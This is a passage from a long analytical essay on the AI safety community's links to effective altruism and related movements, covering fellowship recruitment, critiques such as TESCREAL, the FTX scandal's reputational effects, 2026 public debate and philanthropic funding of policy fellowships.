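Most of the delay disappears because research goes on. Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods and use their existing models to help, so they lose much less than six weeks of progress. Lifland compares this with the effect of "waiting periods". Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. If it kept this up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the forecasting model predicts that AI would be able to do all of that research about two weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks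 later, at the median. Repeated 14-day waits cause a longer delay than a single 42-day wait because they slow each step in which one model helps build the next. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

It would be a mistake to apply the 6% to earlier decisions, because the AI Futures Project modelled a leading lab that postpones one stage of its work and then resumes. A lab that never opens does no research, trains no staff and publishes nothing for others to copy. With a *p* of 0.9 and a gap of three years, the 6% would give a speed-up of only two months, which would seem to settle the argument in favour of those who think the effect was small.

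Anthropic's rivals are also close behind it, so if one company falls back in 2026, another will have a similar model within months. In 2015, by contrast, DeepMind was the only clear example of a leading lab that aimed at AGI, and in 2019 hardly anyone besides OpenAI was prepared to train one language model on thousands of chips. Not starting OpenAI, or not building GPT-3 at full size, would have left a gap that no other company was yet trying to fill.

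The scarcest input to AI research in those years was the belief that AGI was possible and that scale would help to reach it. A LessWrong commenter has argued that safety researchers did only a small part of all the work on AI capabilities, but a much larger part of the work by people who took AGI seriously. Now that most of the industry takes it seriously, one more convinced researcher should matter far less. Another commenter disagreed. He argued that many researchers talk about AGI now because it has become respectable, while a few people still work out what comes next and everybody else follows. He thought this was how Anthropic, which had started far behind OpenAI and DeepMind, caught up with them. If he is right, the people at Anthropic can still affect the pace of AI by choosing what to work on and what to publish, even though a six-week gap in their training schedule would barely affect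 the industry.

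## Recruitment: who joined the field, who stayed away and where people went

Before about 2020, few universities taught students to take AGI seriously, and many of the people who took it seriously had picked up the idea online. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many of today's most prominent safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings with their decision to join the field. Those writings include *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction in which Harry studies magic as a scientist would.

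The extropian email list attracted people in much the same way in the 1990s. The forum LessWrong kept some of its mix of subjects, publishing posts on transhumanism alongside technical research on AI safety, so a newcomer could easily pick up both the hopes for technology and the fears about AI from the same people.

### From a student club to a fellowship

Effective altruism brought the field to university campuses. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes the first general meeting of a revived effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania, with cheap pizza, talk of career plans and a president struggling with his slides. The meeting was mostly like any other club's, but the magazine presents such students as determined to rescue humanity from AI.

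New members soon encountered a standard set of books. Shazeda Ahmed, who has studied the AI safety community, lists them in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Ord's *The Precipice* and MacAskill's books on effective altruism and the far future. Courses came next, and according to *Building the field of AI safety*, a guide to careers in recruiting and training, thousands of people have studied AI safety through BlueDot Impact, which has a small staff and also helps students look for work in the field.

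The best-known step between a course and a job is MATS, a research programme of about three months that pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors. BlueDot Stories' *Why AI Safety Needs Founders* describes how Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's two directors, changed careers because of effective altruism, which he discovered while doing a doctorate in quantum physics in Australia. By early 2026, MATS had trained 446 people in four years, with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, nonprofits and governments.

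In 2023 MATS said it advertised mainly by word of mouth and on the forums, job boards and chat groups that people in AI safety already used. It had also begun to advertise on Twitter and YouTube, but this had brought in few extra applicants. Its participants generally came from the AI safety and effective altruist communities. It wanted people who already hoped to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe and knew the material of an introductory course.

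The programme has since become very hard to get into. About 2,200 people applied for the summer of 2026, and MATS made about 120 offers, one for every 18 applicants. A language model first removed those who clearly fell short. For experimental research, staff then used language models to score each applicant, with half the score depending on research skills. They multiplied that half by 1 if the applicant's experience closely matched the proposed work, by 0.85 if it was from a neighbouring area and by 0.6 if it was from a distant one. On a scale of 100, an excellent researcher from a distant field could therefore lose 20 points before any mentor read the application.

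That is a sensible way to choose people for a short programme, but it favours those already close to the field. Small organisations do the same informally. Alex Altair, an independent researcher hiring for a new team, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger.

### One community, closely connected

Ahmed and four colleagues began studying these networks at Princeton in 2022. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024), they argue that effective altruists, AI safety researchers and people who study extinction had merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares its values and its ways of producing knowledge.

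To find out who worked on AI safety, the team started with the grants of the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's charitable fund. They then analysed four activities that they thought held the community together:

- **Online forums and career advice** let people find each other, publish without peer review and build on one another's work within days.
- **Forecasting** gives members shared estimates of when powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it may be.
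- **Research papers** turn the community's moral concerns into technical problems.
- **Prize competitions** pay people, including outsiders, to work on the questions that the community considers important.

The study opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group and reads *Superintelligence*. The student then takes a job building language models at a technology company and, in the evenings, reads papers on making them safer. Ahmed and her colleagues say this is close to the real path of many recruits. If so, people recruited through fear of AI could end up making it more capable.

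Ahmed found that recruits came mostly from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. She thinks the community is less interdisciplinary than people have claimed. She also found that many joined for the company more than the ideas. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), she recalls people wearing effective altruist clothing who told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community.

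The study shows how the community holds together, but it gives less evidence of how unusual this is. Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine the rival AI ethics community in depth, and that community presumably has its own shared books, favoured employers and circles of friends. They also started from one effective altruist's grants, which makes the movement's influence easier to see. Even so, some of the grants went to outsiders, including computer science professors who wanted a term free of teaching and had not looked into the beliefs behind the money.

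Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and leading critic of effective altruism, also objects to the movement's social make-up. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022), she calls it overwhelmingly white and male. The movement's own figures largely support her. Of the roughly 3,500 people who answered Rethink Priorities' 2022 survey of effective altruists, about two thirds were men and about three quarters were white. However, people chose whether to answer, and many effective altruists have nothing to do with AI.

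A narrow group can still do good research if its members criticise each other's work. The writer Venkatesh Rao, who has known the rationalists for nearly 20 years, thinks they do this only up to a point. In *EA Safety* (2026), he says they are practised at saying whether they are 60% or 80% sure of something, but much less willing to doubt the framework that produced the number. People from a different discipline might notice what the framework leaves out.

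Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, read ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers with an independent check could be as high as 28%. Navaie did not run the same test on ordinary machine learning papers.

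### Who stayed away

Until recently most academics considered AI safety "very fringe", according to David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal who works in the field. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared their reaction to the suspicion people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion.

The field's publishing habits made this worse. Krueger wrote in 2023 that he had asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues. One common answer was, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Others said they were busy or did not know how to write such papers. They often had reason to hurry, and even the fastest conferences take about three months. But a doctoral student who read only conference papers might never see their work. One who found it on LessWrong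 would also find posts about transhumanism and confident claims that many academics thought naive.

The term "AI safety" put off some people who already worked on the subject. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers on making AI systems safe, nearly all of them peer-reviewed. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, which can make a system fail even if it is not superintelligent. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that if people equate safety with preventing extinction, researchers who approach it from other angles may feel excluded. Their review leaves out LessWrong, where much of the research on extinction first appeared, so that research looks more separate from other safety work than it is.

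People who study how AI affects its users have a different complaint. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. They asked about "human research", or collecting data directly from people through experiments, interviews or fieldwork. Of the 93, 32 had a technical background, 26 studied AI in its social setting, 25 worked on governance and ten focused mainly on moral and philosophical questions.

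Every group valued human research more than it practised it. Respondents rated methods for studying four dangers, including human extinction and the loss of people's skills. For a serious and immediate danger, social researchers rated human methods 0.74 points more useful than alternatives such as automated tests, while technical researchers rated them 0.42 points more useful. For extinction, which respondents considered serious but distant, the same statistical model estimates differences of 0.41 points for social researchers and 0.09 for technical ones. Technical researchers therefore valued human research, but saw hardly any advantage in it for studying the danger that most concerned the early safety movement.

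Their main obstacles were practical. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated lack of time 2.6 on average and lack of money 2.3, compared with 1.3 for preferring not to do such work. One researcher had to drop a $300,000 human study, while another said a computational paper cost less than $1,000. Researchers in a young field, pressed for time, would probably choose computational work even without ties to effective altruism or Silicon Valley.

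But some people felt pressure from their colleagues. A doctoral student whose supervisor only wanted to improve test scores and reach AGI planned to "shoehorn in" social questions while appearing to share those priorities. A woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she expected her colleagues to dismiss them as women's work. Bo and colleagues found most of their respondents at a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, where one participant remarked that "the safety groups have money and presence". The survey would largely miss researchers who refuse to attend such a conference, so the divide between safety and ethics may be wider than it suggests.

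The techno-optimist ties explain only part of why academics stayed away. Some people would have avoided any field mainly about extinction, and others disliked the safety field's methods. The field no longer has trouble attracting students. Saphra told Transformer that safety was now a "super, super hot topic", and applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. But the academics' earlier absence still did harm, because few other people were working on the problem, and those few became friends, colleagues and in some cases founders of the same companies.

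### Jobs at the labs

Many effective altruists take career advice from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. It recommends working on problems that are important, solvable and neglected, and for years it ranked AI safety near the top of its list. Ahmed saw people worried about extinction use its job board to find work at OpenAI and Anthropic, and later also at Microsoft and in the British government. She points out that AI safety now gets so much money that it can hardly count as neglected.

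In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong, argued that 80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from its job board. He thought the company had treated departing staff and its own safety teams too badly for anyone to send it newcomers by default. 80,000 Hours replied that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer, and that it would keep listing OpenAI jobs it judged useful for safety. Safety teams need good people, perhaps most of all at careless companies, but a newcomer will struggle to judge from outside whether a company will listen to its safety team.

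Pay and the shortage of other jobs also push people toward AI companies. An average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of what a typical member of OpenAI's technical staff earns. MATS acknowledged in 2023 that some of its alumni could not find safety jobs straight away. Many work alone on short grants, an arrangement one of them later called "too stressful".

In March 2023, Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, closed one of the channel's best-known meeting places, the shared offices in Berkeley that it had opened in August 2021 for people working on AI risk. Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace explained that they were no longer confident that helping this community grow was good for the world. The community had helped to start the leading labs, and it had just discovered what Bankman-Fried had been doing with his customers' money. Habryka also thought that many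 people who called their work alignment research were mainly trying to make the field look respectable.

MATS published a reply to similar criticisms soon afterwards. It said that most of its participants were graduate students in technical subjects who would have worked in AI anyway, and that it paid much less than an industry internship to discourage people who only wanted a career in AI. It roughly estimated that one more typical participant working on safety was worth as much as 5 to 10 typical capabilities researchers, reasoning that most capabilities researchers do work of little consequence.

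Taking the lower figure, let *q* be the share of alumni who go into capabilities, and let *m* be the number of typical capabilities researchers that one of them is worth. The programme then does more good than harm if

5 × (1 − *q*) > *m* × *q*.

If alumni are typical researchers, *m* is 1, and MATS does more good than harm unless more than 83% of them go into capabilities work. But MATS picks very able people, and the leading labs hire some of them. If each is worth 20 typical researchers, the limit falls to 20%. If each is worth 100, it falls to just under 5%.

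The share who went on to work on capabilities seems to be low. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or in methods for controlling AI, and 29% did alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) reported working on capabilities. MATS first reported this figure as 7%, then corrected it after removing people who had not finished the programme in the period covered or had answered late. With the late answers included, it was 4.1%.

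People who have left safety work may be less likely to answer such a survey. About 85 alumni did not reply. If one in ten of them worked on capabilities, the share among all alumni would be about 6%. A later count, posted on a forum for effective altruists, covered more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships and found around 30 (4.5%) at frontier labs outside the safety teams. The person who made the count relied partly on AI tools and on quick judgements about what counted as safety work, so that figure is rough too. But on all these estimates, MATS would still have helped safety more than capabilities, unless its alumni in capabilities are exceptionally influential.

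The figures are much less useful for estimating how many people joined the labs in total. Participants who went to a lab's safety team generally described their work as alignment, so the 49% includes an unknown number of employees of companies that are trying to build AGI. MATS now says that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, but that figure doesn't show how many of them work at labs either.

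The boundary between safety and capabilities jobs is also unclear. Three alumni of the early programmes told MATS that they worked on capabilities. One was at an incubator for start-ups meant to improve safety, another was on Anthropic's pretraining team, and the third did "alignment and pretraining" at Anthropic. Anthropic's safety researchers, meanwhile, might make Claude more reliable and therefore easier to sell, as OpenAI's safety researchers did for its models when they developed RLHF.

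Whether such a move helps depends largely on what the person would have done otherwise. One alumnus paused a doctorate to join an Anthropic team that creates badly behaved models to study them. The alumnus hoped the work would inform safety policies at Anthropic and elsewhere, and also wanted to gain experience with frontier models and save some money. The move looks like a gain for safety research, though the field lost an independent academic.

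Some researchers have gone in the opposite direction. The founder and several staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, came from the labs. They brought knowledge that few outsiders had, but they also had friends at the companies whose models they would test.

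## Public image: what the association did to the field's reputation

Some academics avoided AI safety because LessWrong also published posts on transhumanism. They were judging the field by its associations, which can be reasonable, since people's choice of associates is some evidence of their judgement. But these associations could only put off people who knew about them, and most people had never heard of the extropians or effective altruism.

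A bad reputation passes from one group to another in steps. Somebody has to know the disreputable group, connect it with the other one, and think worse of the other as a result. Let *k* be the share of an audience that knows the first group, *l* the share of those people who make the connection, and *d* the share of those who then change their opinion. The damage reaches a share

*k* × *l* × *d*

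of the audience. Nobody has measured all three for AI safety, but the product can't be larger than *k*, and surveys give a fair idea of *k* for effective altruism.

### Names, money and newspaper stories

The simplest connection is a shared name. The best-known AI safety organisation was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Before it sold the name, anyone who found Kurzweil's predictions silly had a reason to think the institute silly too.

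Shared funders are harder to get rid of. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured, according to Fortune (2025). He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has listed hundreds of groups that want strict AI regulation or a moratorium. She traces much of their money to a few donors connected to effective altruism, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction makes every group that took money from any of these donors look a little worse.

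Newspapers can link effective altruism even to people who have little else in common with it. Amy Kremer, a veteran campaigner for Donald Trump, runs Humans First, which has called for careful regulation of AI. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asked whether she might be the "witting or unwitting conservative face" of a movement that effective altruists had launched.

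Critics' labels link many groups. Rao uses "EA formation" for a network that includes philanthropy, rationalism, AI safety and parts of the AI industry. He says its boundaries are so porous that arguing about who belongs soon becomes pointless. This view is realistic, but it makes it hard for anyone the label covers to show that they don't belong. The label academics use most is TESCREAL.

### The TESCREAL argument

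Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres set out the argument in their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmists expect people to merge with machines and spread through space. Longtermists hold that the welfare of people in the far future should be a main moral priority, perhaps the most important.

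Gebru and Torres first argue that these movements grew out of one another and that the same people appear in several of them. The early history of AI safety supports this. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both on the extropian list, and Ord worked at Bostrom's institute.

Their second premise is that the movements share an aim, which Silva (2026) summarises in *Whose Safety?* as the creation of a superintelligence that will bring either utopia or the end of humanity. On this account, fear of the bad outcome makes believers want to be the first to build it. That describes Altman's 2015 email to Musk very well. It also fits Yudkowsky in 1999, but not in 2024, when his institute was asking governments to stop everyone from building one.

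The most serious charge is a link to eugenics, the movement to improve the human race by controlling who has children. Gebru and Torres argue that the bundle inherited its ideas about IQ from the eugenicists of the early twentieth century. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was later president of Britain's Eugenics Society. In January 2023, Bostrom apologised for an email he had sent to the extropian list in 1996, in which he used a racial slur and claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. He repudiated the email, but his critics could still cite it as evidence of the link.

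The link matters to the critics because they think it leads the field to ignore harm to particular groups. Many people in the bundle are drawn to total utilitarianism, which judges an outcome by the sum of everyone's welfare, including that of people not yet born. By that measure, harm to one group counts for very little beside extinction. Silva quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who said in 2023 that once humanity is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Silva therefore sees the field's neglect of racism as a result of its origins and goals. Gebru and Torres conclude that developers should give up on AGI and build systems for well-defined tasks, which engineers know how to test.

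### Safety as a disguise

A year earlier, Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student in Antwerp, had made a stronger claim, about motives. *Effective Altruism* (Gleiberman, 2023) calls the movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". She writes that by the late 1990s the extropians' libertarian politics had come to embarrass transhumanists who wanted academics and officials to listen to them. In 2002 one of these transhumanists, James Hughes, advised the others to focus on making new technologies safe and sharing them fairly, because this would win more support.

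Transhumanists then had two ways to present their goals as charity. One was to promise that the technology would save lives. In 2002, several years before effective altruism existed, the Singularity Institute asked its supporters whether there was "anywhere else where a small donation would do more good". But this still sounded like hype. The other was to warn about extinction, which Gleiberman thinks worked better because it admitted the main objection in advance, a tactic she calls "inoculation". People who warn about a technology can also expect a say in how the world develops it.

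Her main evidence is Bostrom's 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*. He calculated that settling the galaxies around our own one second sooner would allow more than 10^29 additional human lives. He concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology as fast as possible, even though this figure seems to favor speed. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of one year loses a billionth of it, while lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth. That reduction is therefore worth a delay of about ten million years.

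Gleiberman finds it suspicious that one essay can support both faster technology and warnings about it. But the essay's argument would justify waiting ten million years, which makes it an odd choice if the purpose was to get superintelligence built soon.

She is right that talk of safety helped transhumanists become respectable, as Bostrom's Oxford institute shows. Her evidence about motives is much weaker. Yudkowsky's own account of his change of mind, and his years of advising people not to build what he had once wanted to build, fit sincere fear better than a sales strategy. Her theory works better for company founders, who did go on to build the technology they warned about.

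### Replies to the critics

An argument can be sound whatever else its author believed. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed the statistics of correlation partly to advance eugenics, and Gebru's colleagues use correlations to show that AI systems discriminate. Likewise, anyone who wants to refute Good's argument about machines that design better machines has to find a mistake in the argument itself.

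One of Silva's own examples weakens the inference from a movement's origins to its blind spots, though those origins may still tell us something. Geoffrey Hinton said that digital intelligence replacing humans was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Tegmark's ranking is much the same, but Hinton reached his after a career in neural networks, without passing through any of the seven movements. People can rank extinction above discrimination simply because extinction would kill everyone.

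Many other safety researchers have no ties to these groups either. In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), the scholar and artist Dejan Grba sees the study of existential risk as steeped in techno-utopian fantasy, but he grants that neither that field nor effective altruism is "monolithic". He draws some of his criticisms from people who study the same risks.

The TESCREAL label also covers groups that now fight each other. Ben Goertzel, whose 2010 book *A Cosmist Manifesto* places him under the C, for cosmism, was once research director at Yudkowsky's institute. In September 2026 he attacked the warning that Jacob Coxon had issued on resigning from Anthropic. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, accepts that Coxon's fears seemed sincere but attributes the publicity to a "well orchestrated media manipulation strategy" by an organised group of effective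 altruists, the EA in the acronym.

Gebru and Torres could reply that groups with shared origins often disagree, and that AI safety advocates and techno-optimists both still think superintelligence would be the most important event in history. That is true, and the TESCREAL label describes the groups' shared history accurately enough. But it is much less useful for deciding what to do about AI, because one group wants to ban the technology that another wants immediately.

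### Safety and ethics

Gebru belongs to the field of AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination by systems already in use. Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety both want limits on what companies do. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe two arguments that nonetheless keep the fields apart. Ethics researchers say that speculation about extinction takes money, talent and attention away from people AI is hurting now. Safety researchers say that demands for justice are often too vague for an engineer to act on.

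Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and searched them for 114 terms typical of safety and 102 typical of ethics. They then used a language model to remove irrelevant matches. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms and 609 matched both. They drew a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together.

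By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. To see how much of the pattern could be chance, they repeatedly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the researchers while leaving the co-author network unchanged. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors from each safety researcher to each ethics researcher and counted how many chains ran through the best-connected people.

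| | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chains that run through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Chains that run through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs linked within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because the top two rows show that a few busy authors hold the network together however they are labelled. The bottom row is better evidence of a real gap. But about half the authors in the network had also published work that matched both sets of terms, so the two fields share more subjects than the 83.1% suggests.

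The study also leaves out preprints and blogs, where much of the work on extinction appears, and it would miss people who read each other's work without writing papers together. Nor does it show why the fields are separate. Computer scientists and sociologists seldom write papers together on any subject, and they might have worked separately here even if nobody in AI safety had ever been a transhumanist.

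Silva's study used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and compared the topics of AI safety and AI ethics papers. Safety's share of all papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, overtaking ethics. Because the conferences also grew, the number of safety papers rose even faster, from roughly 35 in 2020 to 1,290 in 2025. Of the ethics papers, 78% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 11% of the safety papers. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

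Part of this contrast comes from the definitions. Each paper could go into only one category, and the definition of ethics included discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial bias counted as ethics. Still, strikingly few of the remaining papers mentioned race at all. The growth also shows that the field's reputation no longer kept it out of the main conferences, whatever academics thought of its origins.

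Some organisations on the ethics side have looked for a middle position. AlgorithmWatch, which works on the present effects of automated decisions, said in a September 2025 paper that it "takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the sole focus". It also distinguished its own concern for the long term from longtermism and effective altruism. That it had to make this distinction suggests that being associated with those movements had become bad for an organisation's reputation, even among people who shared their concern.

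### FTX

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 tied effective altruism to a widely known scandal. Until then, Bankman-Fried, who had put customers' money into Anthropic, had been the movement's most famous success. Torres (2026) writes in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that MacAskill had lunch with him in 2012 and became his moral adviser. Torres, who once worked among researchers on existential risk, lists Bankman-Fried first among the movement's harms.

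How far the damage spread depended on how many people had heard of effective altruism. Rethink Priorities, itself a product of the movement, surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. It estimated that 12% would claim to know the term, but 8% also claimed to know "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. When they asked people to explain effective altruism in their own words, the estimate fell to between 1% and 2%.

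Between 65% and 70% of those who really knew the movement viewed it positively, and 20% to 28% viewed it negatively. Those who also knew about FTX gave it an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who did not. The scandal probably explains some of that gap, but the comparison is based on only about 56 to 112 people (1% to 2% of the sample), and people who follow financial scandals may be more critical in general.

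For the American public in early 2025, *k* was therefore at most about 0.02. Even if everyone who knew of effective altruism had connected it with AI safety and thought worse of AI safety as a result, that would have been about 2% of adults. FTX was better known, at 16%, but at least 14% of adults had heard of FTX and not of effective altruism, and they presumably thought of FTX as a cryptocurrency fraud. Awareness of FTX was three points lower than the year before.

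Awareness of effective altruism was higher among people with more income and education, and among graduates of leading universities. AI safety recruits its researchers, raises its money and seeks political support from these people, and many of them knew who Bankman-Fried was. The scandal must have done far more harm among them than any national survey could detect.

In response, many people who used to call themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety. Most of them probably do care more about AI than about the movement, but dropping the name looks like concealment to a suspicious reader.

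### The autumn of 2026

That suspicion reached a large audience after Coxon resigned in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that more than 110 million people saw his post, and that millions learned for the first time that leading researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction at 10%, 20% or more. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed within hours that he and his colleagues believed the danger was real. More than two dozen members of Congress called for action, while Musk described the episode as a psychological operation.

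People wanted to know who these researchers were, and within a fortnight several writers had published accounts of them. The most thorough was *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* by Duncan (2026), a software engineer. It describes a winter solstice ceremony in Berkeley where nearly 500 people, some of them employees of AI organisations, sang and listened to readings about the possible end of humanity as the lights went out. It also covers workshops that former participants call coercive and a splinter sect whose members have been linked to six deaths. Two days after the essay appeared, Huxiu published a Chinese translation, *性、AI与末日浩劫* (2026).

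Torres called effective altruism "a dangerous cult" that same week. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) imagined a country that paid "oddball drone bloggers" to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people, instead of asking aviation engineers how to stop drones from hitting airliners. The satire is a version of the ethics researchers' complaint about distraction, and it works only if the reader already thinks superintelligent AI is about as likely as the dogs.

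In October, *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (Gyges, 2026) called everyone outside the Berkeley group "in effect, a smokescreen" for it. No evidence could count against this claim, because a safety researcher with no connection to Berkeley is, on this view, part of the smokescreen.

The numbers don't support it either. Roytburg and Miller counted 9,634 people whose conference papers matched only safety terms. Even if everybody at the solstice ceremony had been one of them, the attendees would have made up about 5% of that total. This small group clearly had more influence in the early years than its size suggests, but most of the people now publishing on AI safety have probably never been to a solstice.

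Duncan's argument is better than his title suggests. He says the people he describes are a social scene, not a secret society, and asks who checks their work when friendships, funding and love affairs link people across the same organisations. Huxiu's summary of the essay puts the core at 40 or 50 people, including both the evaluators of AI systems and the people whose systems they evaluate. The remedies it lists are compulsory disclosure of interests, independent replication and outside supervision. A field without odd rituals would need these safeguards too, and safety researchers who resent the word "cult" could adopt them without conceding anything else.

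### What the public believes

The movement's reputation worsened, but its main worry spread. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Axios wrote that lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people were asking why companies were racing towards a technology that its own builders thought might destroy humanity. Some of that alarm may fade, and people who read a frightening post don't necessarily believe it. Still, this was a large audience for an idea that most academics had considered fringe a few years earlier.

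Safety groups pay for publicity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects to make popular content about AI safety and planned to spend $100,000 a month. Sacks would presumably say that the donors' money had turned the public against the AI industry, but $1.2 million a year is not much for doing that in a country of more than 300 million people.

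Other causes are easier to find. Fortune (2026) considered why Coxon's warning spread so much further than earlier ones. When Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak about the dangers, most people were still amazed by ChatGPT, and data centres were not yet a political issue. Three opinion trackers found that a majority of Americans came to oppose data centres in February and March 2026. By the time Coxon resigned, much of the public already disliked the AI industry for reasons unrelated to superintelligence and was ready to believe the worst about it.

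This again raises the ethics researchers' question of whether warnings about extinction make the public care less about discrimination or false information, as they would if people can only worry about so much. In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), the Zurich political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. All of them then rated how worried they were about various dangers.

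The headlines about extinction made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Every group was more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

That is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument. It doesn't settle the form that Gebru and other researchers care about most, which concerns competition for grants, jobs and legislators' time. Even if people can worry about two problems at once, money a foundation spends on one isn't available for the other. The experiments also measured reactions to only a few headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect.

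The movement's main fear, extinction, could spread while the movement's reputation was falling, mostly because very few people knew that the fear was associated with a movement. People heard about it from Hinton, from an Anthropic employee who had given up his shares, or from an online video. Some heard about it from groups that had joined the cause for their own reasons. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a statement of principles on AI whose signatories included labour unions and a conservative think tank. These allies do not necessarily share the fear of extinction, and some of the videos that safety groups pay for never mention it.

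Attacks on people who raised concerns did not always discredit the concerns either. A columnist for The Daily Wire, a conservative website, was certain that Coxon's resignation was "an op" but wrote that the concerns "still should be taken seriously". Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Trump administration officials had by then made effective altruism a target. Forlini (2026) reported in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the officials' critics called this a distraction from the public's growing concern.

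Since the estimate that 1% to 2% of Americans know effective altruism was made, national newspapers and the White House have introduced the term to many more people, usually as the name of something sinister. If the share who know of it, *k*, has risen from 2% to 20%, the largest possible damage has risen tenfold, and people who first hear of the movement as a cult will be less forgiving than those who first heard of it as a charity. Among people in Rethink Priorities' survey who didn't know the movement, half of Republicans and two thirds of Democrats liked a short, neutral description of it. Republicans are also the voters most likely to have heard about it from the administration since then.

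## Access to government: doors opened and doors closed

Few Americans had heard of effective altruism by early 2025, but Moskovitz's money had been helping to staff offices in Washington for about three years. The arrangement worked best in 2023, when AI companies and AI safety advocates were asking governments for much the same things. In May, Altman told a Senate committee that companies should need a licence to build the most powerful models. Two weeks later he, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so safety researchers could now tell ministers that the companies agreed about the danger.

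### From a donor to a desk

In the United States, foundations funded fellowships and think tanks whose people joined officials' staffs and sometimes influenced government rules.

The best-known fellowship belongs to the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had helped to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. While there, he noticed that technical people seldom got a start in policy because hiring them without policy experience was risky. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) describes his solution, in which fellows train part-time for about ten weeks and then interview with congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. If a fellow and a host suit each other, Horizon pays the fellow to work there full time for a year or two. In 2023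 most fellows earned $105,000 a year, well below what a technology company would have paid them.

Open Philanthropy set the programme up and spent almost $3 million on its first class. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Good Ventures, another foundation run by Moskovitz and his wife, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. That was more than four times the $2.66 million Horizon had spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit.

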